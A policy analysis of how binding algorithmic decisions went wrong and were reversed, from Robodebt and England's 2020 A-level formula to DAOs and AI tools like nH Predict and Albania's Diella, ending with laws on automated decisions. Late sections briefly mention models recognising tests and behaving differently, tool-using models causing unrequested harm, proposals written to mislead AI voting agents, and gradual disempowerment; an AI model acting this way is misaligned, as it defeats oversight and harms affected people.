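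The US case *Van Loon v Department of the Treasury* (2024) dealt with smart contracts that nobody controlled. Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that mix many people's cryptocurrency so that payments are hard to trace. The Treasury imposed sanctions on it in August 2022, saying that criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion, including money stolen by North Korean hackers. Joseph Van Loon and five other users sued, with financial support from the exchange Coinbase.

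The law the Treasury relied on lets the government block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. A trial judge ruled for the Treasury, but a federal appeals court disagreed about the contracts that no one could alter. In 2020, more than 1,000 volunteers had taken part in a procedure that permanently removed the developers' power to change them. The appeals court reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that an owner can keep others out. Nobody could stop anyone from using these contracts, and they had kept working after the sanctions.

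The judges recognised that criminals used Tornado Cash but thought that Congress, rather than a court, should update the law. Their reading of the word "property" is persuasive. It also gives developers an incentive that a legislature might not want, to make a program impossible to correct so that it is beyond this kind of sanction. Arbitrum's contracts would not have the same protection, because nine people can replace them.

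The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The ruling did not protect the people who built the service. That August a New York jury convicted one of its developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the money-laundering and sanctions charges.

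## How the cases compare: granting authority, contesting errors, reversing them

Reversing an error for everyone it harmed took hours in some of these cases and years in others, and in several it has never happened. The table gives the time from the first harm to that reversal or, where nobody repaired the earlier harm, to when the error stopped. It also adds the case of England's 2020 A-level grades.

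| Case | Source of authority | Override | Who had to prove the error | First harm to general reversal | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | None for averaged income | No routine staff check | The person | 4 years 10 months until the refund promise | Employers' pay records |
| Australian payment cancellations | Section 6A, but without the judgement the law required | None once an official found no reasonable excuse | Outside lawyers found it | 2 years 3 months until the first pause | Payments continue |
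| Michigan fraud findings | Contracts and agency settings | Staff had to apply the same rules | The accused, within 30 days | 3 years 10 months until the review ended | Trained staff |
| Arkansas care hours | State rule without proper notice | None | The recipient | 2 years 4 months until a temporary ban | None approved |
| Idaho care budgets | State agency's formula | Narrow "health and safety" review | The participant | Court restored budgets, but no new tool by January 2026 | Old tool with a minimum budget |
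| Australian aged care | *Aged Care Act 2024* and rules | None between ongoing levels | The older person, within 28 days | None after 13 months | None in use |
| US kidney waiting times | Federal law and network policies | Surgeons can refuse a kidney but not redirect it | Hospitals, from old records | Start unclear; repair began 5 months after the ban | Race-neutral estimates |
| UK liver offers | National offering scheme | None over who gets the offer | Critics of the score | None | Hospitals choose among their patients |
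| US and Korean trading halts | Exchange rules | None for traders | No useful appeal | None needed; most halts are short | Trading resumes by auction |
| Flash crash trades | Exchange rules | None at the time | Nobody; exchanges set one cut-off | Hours | Normal trading |
| Knight Capital | Exchange rules | Knight could stop its own system | Knight | None for most trades | No tested shutdown procedure |
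| China's circuit breaker | Market rule | None | The regulator judged it | 4 trading days until suspension | Trading without the rule |
| The DAO | Code and terms of sale | None | Investors, to the whole network | 33 days | None; developers wrote a refund contract |
| Compound | Code that token holders approved | None for rewards | Members noticed it | About 2 weeks until the fix; many kept the excess | None |
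| MakerDAO | Code | None for finished auctions | Borrowers | None | Full shutdown, unused |
| Beanstalk | One-day emergency vote | None | Nobody could contest it | None | None |
| Quoine | Trading contract | None at the time | Quoine | Next day, in breach of contract | None |
| KelpDAO ether | Arbitrum's constitution and code | Security Council | Rival claimants, in court | Frozen after 3 days; ownership undecided in May | Relief fund |
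| Binance assets on Arbitrum | Arbitrum's constitution and code | Security Council | Binance | Frozen in about a day; no release before 22 December | None |
| A-level grades | Ministerial direction and regulator's rules | None for teachers | Schools, on appeal | 4 days | Teachers' grades |

Public-sector challenges succeeded more often when they attacked the grant of authority than when they attacked the formula, as in Robodebt and Arkansas. Idaho's was the only case in which a judge rejected a formula because it was unreliable. Australia's aged-care algorithm has a firmer legal basis, which may be why its critics have looked to Parliament for a remedy. It is better to grant authority carefully than carelessly, but a careful grant can make a mistake harder to remove if the mistake is lawful.

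Individual appeals seldom changed the rule for anyone else. The remedies that reached people who had not complained required institutions to find those affected, as with US kidney patients who had lost waiting time.

### England's A-level grades, 2020

A-levels are the main exams English students take to enter university. In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of COVID-19. It wanted grades to follow a similar pattern to those of earlier years, and Ofqual, the exams regulator, designed a formula to produce them.

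Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would most likely have got and ranked the students in each subject at their school. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), research suggests that teachers are better at ranking students than at predicting their grades. Their predictions would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent in one year. For larger groups, the formula therefore kept the ranking but replaced the predicted grades with a distribution based on the school's own results in that subject over three years. It adjusted this distribution if the 2020 students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors.

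Ofqual illustrated the first step with a school where 89 students had taken a subject over three years. Six got an A*, 11 an A and 21 a B, while four failed. If 30 similar students took the subject there in 2020, the school would get about two A*s, four As and seven Bs before any further adjustment. The student ranked seventh would get a B even if her teacher had predicted an A, and the student ranked last would probably fail because some earlier students had.

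This method does not work with only a few students, so teachers' predictions counted for more in small groups and decided the grades in the smallest. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools but by only 0.3 points at sixth-form and further-education colleges. Smaller classes at independent schools probably explain part of the difference.

Ofqual had tested the formula on the 2019 results. It predicted the exact grade for 68 per cent of history students, 61 per cent of mathematics students and 27 per cent of Italian students. In mathematics, about 33,000 of the 83,898 students would have received a different grade from the one they earned, but only about 3,300 would have been more than one grade out. Ofqual emphasised that more than 90 per cent of predictions were within one grade in 51 of the 55 subjects, excluding schools with fewer than ten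 entries. All these figures assume that schools had ranked their students correctly.

Ofqual also said that the formula matched exam results about as often as ordinary marking matches a senior examiner's grade. That is a reasonable comparison of overall accuracy, but a student who doubts an exam mark can ask someone to look at her paper again. In 2020 there was no exam paper to review, so an exceptional student at a school with poor past results had no way to show her ability.

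The day before students got their grades, Ofqual's *Response to the Secretary of State's announcement of 12 August 2020* (2020) defended the method as the fairest available. The formula had lowered 39.1 per cent of A-level grades from the teachers' predictions (about 281,000 of 718,276), mostly by one grade, and raised 2.2 per cent. Many of the lowered grades may have been right, since teachers had been generous, but nobody can know what grades students would have earned in the exams.

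On 17 August, four days after results day, Ofqual gave every student the teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher. Its chair, Roger Taylor, apologised and acknowledged that appeals had put a burden on schools (*Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, 2020). Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, said there were "more significant inconsistencies than can be resolved through an appeals process" (Research Professional News, *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades*). Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had already gone back to teachers' grades (Lough, *U-turn will mean A-level and GCSE teacher grades stand*, 2020). Exam boards applied the change to results they had already issued, so students did not have to appeal (Ofqual, *Changes to awarding GCSE AS A level EPQ AEA summer 2020*, 2020).

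The fallback to teachers' grades made it harder to compare students from different years. Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* found that these grades averaged about half a grade higher than those of previous years, but that the teachers had not introduced any substantial new bias.

### Why some reversals took days and others years

Exam boards had held the teachers' grades since June, and Ofqual had data on the lowered grades about a week before results day, but the reversal came only after students saw their results. The timing suggests that visible harm prompted the reversal, perhaps helped by Scotland's example, and that it took only days because the teachers' grades were already available as a replacement.

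Visibility could also explain the quick reversals after the flash crash, when some shares sold for one cent, and in The DAO, where anyone could watch the ether leave. Errors that were harder to see lasted longer, including the late starting dates for kidney patients and the unlawful cancellations of jobseekers' payments. But Robodebt continued for almost three years after newspapers reported its wrong debts, and MakerDAO's borrowers never got compensation for losses that everyone could see. Visibility seems almost essential for a quick reversal, but it is not sufficient.

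An error is also more likely to be reversed if it affects everyone at once, because people can see that they have the same problem. A-level students all got their results on one morning. Robodebt and Michigan's system accused people over months or years, so each person could easily believe that the mistake was their own. But MakerDAO's failed auctions took place on a single day and Knight Capital's trades within an hour, and neither led to a general reversal.

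The people who waited longest for a reversal were often poor, ill or disabled, while The DAO's investors waited 33 days. The A-level formula affected families with more influence. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reported similar adjustments across socio-economic groups, with larger reductions at A and A* for better-off students. Power does not explain every case. Knight could not get most of its trades cancelled, and seven disabled people in Arkansas, with a legal aid lawyer, stopped a formula that affected thousands.

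The contrast between Arkansas and Idaho suggests that a ready fallback helps a reversal go smoothly, but it explains less about when the reversal begins. Australia could have gone back to requesting employers' pay records at any point during Robodebt, and Michigan's staff could have taken over fraud decisions sooner. The Australian department that was cancelling jobseekers' payments needed no new procedure to stop, but it waited more than nine months after lawyers first raised the problem.

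Some institutions also had a financial reason to leave errors uncorrected. Robodebt and Michigan's system brought in money, and MakerDAO's token holders would have had to pay for any compensation. The government earned nothing from lower A-level grades. Financial interest is a weaker explanation for delays in the case of the cancelled payments, where the savings from about 1,000 people were tiny for a national government, and in the case of kidney waiting times, where the network had no obvious financial interest in the error. Poor communication and inattention can delay a reversal as long as self-interest can.

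These causes often occur together, so about 20 cases are not enough to tell how much each one matters. The A-level grades case had almost every condition for a fast reversal, while Robodebt had almost none besides a fallback. Still, the cases suggest that public pressure and money mainly affect when an institution decides to act, while its records and fallback affect how long the reversal then takes.

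### Does a human reviewer help?

Many governments try to prevent such errors by requiring human involvement. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) reviews 41 such policies. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 emphasise an official's discretion to depart from the algorithm's output, and seven require "meaningful" human input.

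Green argues that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The policies then create a false sense of security and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for a bad algorithm. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would review that justification before the agency could adopt the system.

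An experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre supports part of this argument. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI. The professionals were as likely to follow the biased advice as the fair advice, according to EU Policy Lab (2025). An earlier summary by EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that they largely ignored the AI. Both findings can be true if they followed each kind of advice equally rarely. Either way, they did not filter out discrimination, and their own biases still affected the outcome when the AI was fair.

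Studies of judges are also mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes a trial of a risk tool. Judges who saw the tool's recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time, and their errors about who would reoffend did not differ significantly from those of judges without it. In one laboratory study, people changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, the advice made people more accurate, but still less accurate than the algorithm alone.

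The number of overrides is a poor measure of whether a reviewer is useful. Suppose an algorithm makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and gets ten wrong. A reviewer who reverses 30 of them at random will, on average, correct three errors and create 27 new ones, leaving 34 wrong decisions. Reviewers help only if they can tell which decisions are wrong, and they may do worse than chance at this. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

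Some evidence points the other way. *Man and machine* reports that some judges outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they used information it did not have. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for people checking debt claims in lawsuits the debtor has not answered. The tool cited the documents relevant to each legal requirement. In 204 paired comparisons, it raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from roughly 88 to 94 per cent, and cut review time by more than a quarter. Reviewers using it made 62 per cent fewer errors about the balance owed.

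A person could check the answers in that task against a document, but a reviewer in Robodebt or Michigan who saw only averaged wages could not have checked anyone's weekly earnings. Reviewers also need the power to act on what they find. Australia's aged-care assessors lack that power, and Idaho's staff largely lost it.

Kidneys given to US patients out of waiting-list order were distributed unequally, which suggests that giving people discretion creates its own risks. A human reviewer seems worth having if they have better information and real authority, and if somebody checks the results. Otherwise, requiring human review may do little more than make a person nominally responsible for the algorithm's decision.

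### The dispute over nH Predict

Critics of nH Predict say an insurer's targets can also take away a reviewer's freedom. The tool estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. It came from naviHealth, which the US health insurer UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. In 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued over its use in Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that provide federal health cover to older Americans. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) summarises their allegation that the companies used the tool to deny care in violation of the insurance agreements.

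The most specific allegation comes from the health news site STAT, whose investigation found that managers had set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the length the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a projected stay of 20 days, the margin would be about five hours. If managers enforced this goal, the estimate was binding in practice, whatever formal power staff had to depart from it.

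The company denies that the tool determines coverage. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* described it as a guide to the help a patient may need and said that coverage decisions follow federal criteria and the terms of the plan. Frequent agreement between the tool's estimates and coverage decisions would not disprove this. What happened to employees who approved stays longer than the tool estimated would be better evidence.

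Some of that evidence may now come out. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that on 9 March 2026 a judge granted the plaintiffs' requests for documents wholly or partly in six of seven categories. In May, the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence on a class action to September. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that in August the two sides were still arguing about which defences the company could raise. The court had not yet decided whether the tool determined anyone's coverage.

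### A sample made mostly of failures

These cases cannot show how often binding algorithms fail, because they are not a random sample. Most are known because something went wrong and a court, auditor, journalist or angry user then wrote about it. Scotland's automatic heating payments attract little attention when they arrive on time. If ten systems had failed badly, those ten would have produced most of the documents whether there were 20 systems in total or 20,000.

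It is also a poor guide to whether people would have done better. Arkansas never established how often its nurses set the wrong hours, and the department responsible for Australian aged care has not published a comparison between its algorithm and assessors working independently. In Michigan, auditors had found costly errors in the old process, but their estimate does not show how many people staff had wrongly accused. Unusually, Ofqual published figures for both the formula and the teachers in the A-level case, but the exams that could have shown which was more accurate never took place.

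The times to reversal are also biased, because they include only errors that somebody found. In the kidney case, a faulty number delayed patients for years before anyone corrected it. Errors that nobody has noticed are continuing, so the typical wait is probably longer than the table suggests.

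## Whether these precedents carry over to more capable AI

Most of the software in these cases did one job, following rules that people had written. The leading AI models of 2026 learn their behaviour from data and can attempt almost any office task. The older systems and AI share many problems, including bias, error and weak accountability, according to the Parliament of Australia chapter on automated decisions. The law can also make their outputs binding in the same ways. Section 6A of Australia's social security law refers only to "computer programs", so it seems to cover a language model as well as a benefit calculator. The biggest difference is in how anyone could check the result.

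### From written rules to learned models

Once Idaho had disclosed its care formula, an outside expert could see that K.C.'s age had lowered her budget by $3,190.68. A language model has no separate entry for age that an expert could read in this way. Its output comes from calculations on a vast set of numbers adjusted during training, and researchers cannot yet trace most decisions through them. An expert with a complete copy of the model could run it on K.C.'s answers and still not know which answer had lowered her budget.

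Running a model twice on the same case may give different results, because many models generate text partly at random and suppliers often replace one version with another. An agency that wants reproducible decisions has to keep the exact model version, the instructions and the evidence for each case.

This also unsettles some of the law. Because the program in *Quoine* always gave the same output for the same input, the majority looked at what its programmer had known. The people who train a general model don't decide in advance how it will handle a particular trade. It would be easier to apply Lord Mance's test, which depends on what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the result.

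Unlike a formula, a language model can also write an explanation of its decision and answer objections, which may help a claimant find out what evidence is missing. But the same model generates the explanation, which may not describe how it reached the result. An examiner in Michigan who doubted a fraud finding had little to read, whereas a language model may produce a plausible defence of its finding. That defence will help the examiner only if it cites documents that can settle the point.

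### Which errors a better model might have caught

Some of the past errors were slips that a capable model would probably have noticed. Robodebt's software counted some wages twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. Compound's new code used the wrong comparison sign, and The DAO's code paid members before reducing their balances. A model that compared Australia's amended law with the payment-cancellation software might have pointed out that the law's "must" had become "may". In Michigan, a model could at least have read Kristen Mendyk's statement that her error was unintentional.

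AI might also have removed the practical excuse for averaging income. Human Services sent far more letters than its officers could have followed up by hand. The department already had the power to demand pay records, and software agents might have handled that many cases by writing to employers, chasing replies and reading payslips. Any debts would then have been based on people's actual earnings.

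The department had ignored government lawyers, tribunal members and an outside law firm when they found fault with averaging, and it would have ignored an accurate model too. Other outcomes were choices about who should bear a cost or a risk, such as MakerDAO's refusal to compensate borrowers and the Australian government's decision to stop assessors changing aged-care levels. More capable software would not have changed the aims behind those choices.

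More capable AI could have made a bad aim easier to pursue. Robodebt's notices explained so little that they looked arbitrary, and the department never defended income averaging before the tribunal's higher level. With a model that could write a tailored and persuasive defence of every debt, the department might have discouraged more people from appealing and won more of the appeals that went ahead.

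### Albania's AI minister

Albania has made the boldest claim to have given an AI public authority. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, until then a chatbot on the government's online portal, as a member of his cabinet. Dawn (2025) reported that Diella would make all decisions on public tenders. Parliament approved the cabinet's programme with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber while the opposition boycotted the vote (Fortune, 2025), although the tender system Diella was supposed to run did not yet exist.

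Albania's planned AI procurement system still did not exist in November 2026. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) described Diella, the virtual minister, as technically still a chatbot and quoted an IT expert who saw no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. Later that year, the Albanian Government announced that experts had written 450 pages of specifications for the procurement system and that the World Bank had no objection to them. On 17 November, Rama said the government was ready to start building it, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*.

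The promise has also shrunk. In a speech published by the Albanian Government, Rama said the "competent commission" would make the final decision using information from Diella. In November, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni*, he repeated that people would decide and added that losing bidders could check the process by hand. Under this design, Diella's outputs would be advisory.

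Diella's outputs could easily become binding in practice. The plan is for Diella to handle the technical specifications, calculate the spending limit and evaluate the bids, drawing on more than 40 public registries. A commission that knows a tender only through these outputs can disagree with them but will have little basis for doing so. The manual check is therefore the most important part of the plan, though it seems to rely on losing bidders to find the mistakes.

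Whoever maintains such a system could also influence every tender at once. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Those tenders did not include Diella's development, and prosecutors had not indicted anyone as of August 2026. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes another worry in the region, that politicians will use such avatars as scapegoats for unpopular decisions.

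### AI-drafted arbitration awards

In arbitration, the two sides of a dispute agree to accept a private arbitrator's decision, called an award, instead of going to court. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI Arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that need no live witnesses. Mayer Brown (2025) called it the first tool a major arbitral institution had used to generate awards. The association trained it on arbitrators' reasoning from more than 1,500 construction cases, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

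In the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitration process, the parties submit their documents and correct the AI's summary of the case. The AI then drafts an award, which a human arbitrator may revise or reject before signing, as Georgetown Law's *AI Arbitration* explains. The draft is advisory, and the signed award is binding because the parties agreed in advance that it would be. Partly because both parties must also consent to the use of AI, the tool had produced no awards by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The association's *AI Arbitrator* page advertises savings of 35 to 45 per cent in cost and 20 to 25 per cent in time, but at that point those figures could not have come from completed cases.

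Letting people correct the facts before a decision improves on Michigan and Arkansas, where they usually had to do so afterwards. A mistake that survives this stage may be harder to fix, because courts rarely reopen the merits of an award. Courts may intervene if the arbitrator left too much to the machine, and a decision in Canada set aside an award for overreliance on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone would detect overreliance in an award without glaring errors. The arbitrator's record of changes to the draft would be some evidence, although an arbitrator who agrees with a good draft has no reason to change it.

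### Medicare reviews and votes in DAOs

In January 2026 the US government began a pilot called WISeR in six states. Private companies use AI to help review requests for Medicare to cover treatments that officials consider prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency in charge, requires a licensed clinician to make any decision to refuse coverage, so the software's recommendations to refuse are officially only advisory.

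The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a reason to refuse too often, although the agency also planned to judge them on quality. As in the nH Predict lawsuit, one question is whether a clinician can repeatedly disagree with the software and keep their job.

An AI agent that votes in a DAO has more direct authority than any of these tools. The smart contract checks whether the vote comes from an account with voting power, but not whether a person made the choice, so an agent's vote counts as soon as it is cast. In 2025 the NEAR Foundation, which supports another blockchain, was developing AI delegates that would learn members' preferences and vote for them, as a remedy for low turnout. It is hard to tell how many votes already come from AI, because the ledger shows the account but not who or what controls it.

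Low turnout would magnify the agents' influence. At the median turnout, people cast votes worth 4.3 per cent of a DAO's tokens, so agents that controlled another 5 per cent and always voted the same way could outvote them all. Many agents may also run on the same model, and a proposal written to mislead that model could then win all their votes. A waiting period before the result takes effect would help only if some people were still reading the proposals.

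### Arguments for giving AI more authority

Officials are inconsistent, and two of Arkansas's nurses could have given the same person different hours of care. One model, run under the same conditions, should treat two identical files alike. Kate Chaney, the MP behind Australia's bill to control automated decisions, accepts that automation can make routine decisions faster and more consistently and free staff for complex cases, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026).

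Real files are never identical, though, and a language model may respond to differences that should not matter. If two people with the same needs describe them differently, the more articulate one may get more care. Human assessors can also be swayed by how people describe their needs, but they can visit the home and check, for example, whether someone can reach the kitchen.

Speed is also valuable, because people who need care may wait months for a decision, as they did in Arkansas. Faster decisions help less when people are waiting because money or organs are scarce. Where speed does help, an agency can get much of the benefit by letting software approve claims but not refuse them, as Scotland does with heating payments. That doesn't work for kidneys, because offering one to a patient means passing over another patient.

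The best argument for delegation is that an agency can test a model on thousands of cases. It could take 10,000 old cases, change only the claimant's race or age in each, and count how often the decision changed. It couldn't test a nurse this way, because the nurse would remember having already assessed the same person. The agency could also compare a new version of the model with the old one before using it to decide anyone's payments.

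Past institutions did not always use the tests they had. Ofqual knew how often its formula missed students' exact grades and went ahead, and Australia's health department was advised to run its aged-care classification for a period without letting it affect funding. Testing on old cases can also preserve old mistakes. If nurses had given people with dementia too few hours, a model that copied the nurses would score very well. A good test needs some cases where independent experts have established the right answer, and a rule that a bad result stops the launch.

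### Arguments against it

People can contest a formula's decision by finding a wrong input or a wrong sum. If a model weighs a whole file and gives an overall judgement, there may be no specific mistake to point to. Supporters of AI can reply that human judgement is no easier to inspect. A model could also tell each person, in their own language, what evidence would change the decision, and an independent reviewer could add that evidence and run the model again to check this.

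That reply is persuasive if outsiders can use the same version of the model that made the decision. Australia's health department took 11 months to publish information about a much simpler set of equations. Commercial suppliers may also resist disclosure, as the publisher of the assessment Idaho chose did when it refused to release the manual.

Critics also worry about correlated errors, where one model makes the same mistake everywhere. Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims a year, including 3,000 from people with irregular earnings. Its officials get 6 per cent wrong, more or less at random, so they make 6,000 errors. Suppose a model would get every claim with irregular earnings wrong and every other claim right, so it would make 3,000 errors.

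The model has halved the number of errors, but the people it harms are less able to get a correct decision by applying again. If an official wrongly refuses someone, the next official has a 94 per cent chance of deciding correctly. The model will give someone with irregular earnings the same wrong answer however often they apply, and they will perhaps get it from every other agency that bought the model. An appeal officer who consults the model will get that answer too.

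When software makes the same error in many cases, one correction can fix it for everyone. The US transplant network restored patients' lost waiting time with one policy, whereas 6,000 unrelated mistakes would each have to be found separately. But a shared error is also harder to escape until somebody decides to correct it. Robodebt's central error was the same in every case and still lasted more than four years.

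*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that governments and companies have had to take some account of people's interests because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and carry out instructions. In the paper's account, that dependence weakens as AI replaces people in these roles, even if no AI rebels and each replacement looks sensible. People might keep the vote but lose much of the practical influence that makes institutions respond to them. Changes in the economy, culture and government could then reinforce one another until they were very hard to undo.

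Arkansas is a small example of how authority given to software can become hard to take back. Little more than two years after the formula replaced nurses' judgement, the state had no approved way to return to nurses making the decisions. If an agency stops training people to make decisions, its ability to fall back on them will probably weaken every year.

In many of these cases people took authority back, through courts, ministers or a change of software, but this depended on tribunal members, lawyers, teachers and programmers who could still do the work themselves. Keeping people in charge did not guarantee decent treatment either, since people designed Robodebt and misled the Ombudsman about it. Each case also involved a single task in an institution that people otherwise ran, so these cases can neither confirm nor refute a prediction about AI taking over many roles at once.

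### Harmful conduct and the power to halt

None of the older systems could act outside its task. Michigan's software could wrongly accuse a claimant of fraud, but it could not make up witnesses to support the accusation. A language model that can send emails, run code and open accounts might do harm that nobody asked for or foresaw.

Testing before launch may not reveal this, because models can sometimes recognise a test and may behave differently outside it. An agency also can't treat a model's good answers about law or ethics as proof of how it will use real accounts.

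These doubts are a reason to limit which decisions a model can make and also which systems it can access, a restriction that a formula for care hours did not need.

A fast way to stop a model is another safeguard. If an operator could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, a firm losing money at Knight Capital's average rate in 2012 would lose about $6 million in that time, a small fraction of what Knight lost.

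Being able to stop a system helps only if someone is willing to give the order. Human Services paused Robodebt easily enough after the news stories of Christmas 2016, but the people in charge did not want to end it. Stopping a system also does not return the money or restore the care that people have already lost. An agency that relies on a company's model would therefore need its own way to stop the model and a fallback for the cases left undecided.

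### The new laws and bills

Lawmakers have responded with disclosure duties, rights for the people affected and requirements for human oversight.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's disclosure duty | Starts on 10 December 2026 | Describe significant automated decisions in privacy policies |
| Australia's general framework for government | In development | Not yet settled |
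| Australia's Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026 | Introduced on 7 September 2026 | Transparency, human override for high-risk decisions and a right to review |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Automated-decision rules in force since 5 February 2026 | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest |
| EU AI Act, oversight duties | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | People who can understand, override and stop high-risk systems |

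Australia's Privacy Act requires the organisations it covers to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information they use in automated decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, and what kinds of decisions these are. The duty is not limited to generative AI or fully automated decisions, according to Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making*. This breadth is useful because many outputs are binding in practice but not formally. But a general statement in a privacy policy would not have told a Robodebt recipient how the software had calculated her debt.

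Disability groups want firmer limits. People with Disability Australia's *Consultation for Guidance on Transparency in Automated Decision Making* (2026) asks for a ban on automated decisions when the case is complex, when the person cannot understand the explanation, or when the decision would remove support or income essential to their health. The precedents best support the third limit, since paying someone later cannot undo weeks without care. The second limit could make a person with a severe cognitive disability wait longer for an approval that software could give at once. Applying it only to unfavourable decisions would avoid this.

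The dispute is pressing because the government is introducing automated tools into the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled Australians. Santow and Sacher (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, criticised a bill that would allow automated decisions in the scheme with few safeguards. They wanted the bill to include effective oversight and review, and to specify which decisions were safe to automate.

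Kate Chaney MP's bill would set one standard for all federal agencies. The Medical Republic reported that it would implement the Robodebt inquiry's recommendations on automation. Chaney says people would have a right to a fast review, and staff would have to be able to override high-risk decisions. If the law classed aged-care funding levels as high-risk, officials would regain the power to override them, which they lost in 2025. Labor has a majority in the House of Representatives, so the bill can't pass without government support.

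The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026) expects new laws that authorise automated decisions to include transparency requirements and safeguards. Naming a minister or agency head as the decision-maker makes clear whom to sue or question in Parliament. But if a learned model made the decision, the person answerable for it may be unable to find out why.

The UK has moved towards permitting automated decisions. Its 2025 Act replaced the British version of the GDPR's Article 22 with a rule that generally allows significant automated decisions if the organisation tells the person and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data. The safeguards apply only where a decision had no "meaningful human involvement", which gives organisations a reason to argue that a hurried review counts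 as meaningful. The Act also lacks one of the most valuable protections in the 2023 Arkansas settlement, the continued payment of a benefit while someone contests its removal.

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed oversight rules. Companies must design high-risk systems so that a person can disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include decisions about public benefits, credit, education and jobs. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them.

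The Act might not have covered the worst of the older systems. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, which fairly describes Robodebt's averaging and Michigan's logic trees. A government could therefore face stricter duties for using a language model to read payslips than for applying a crude formula without checking them.
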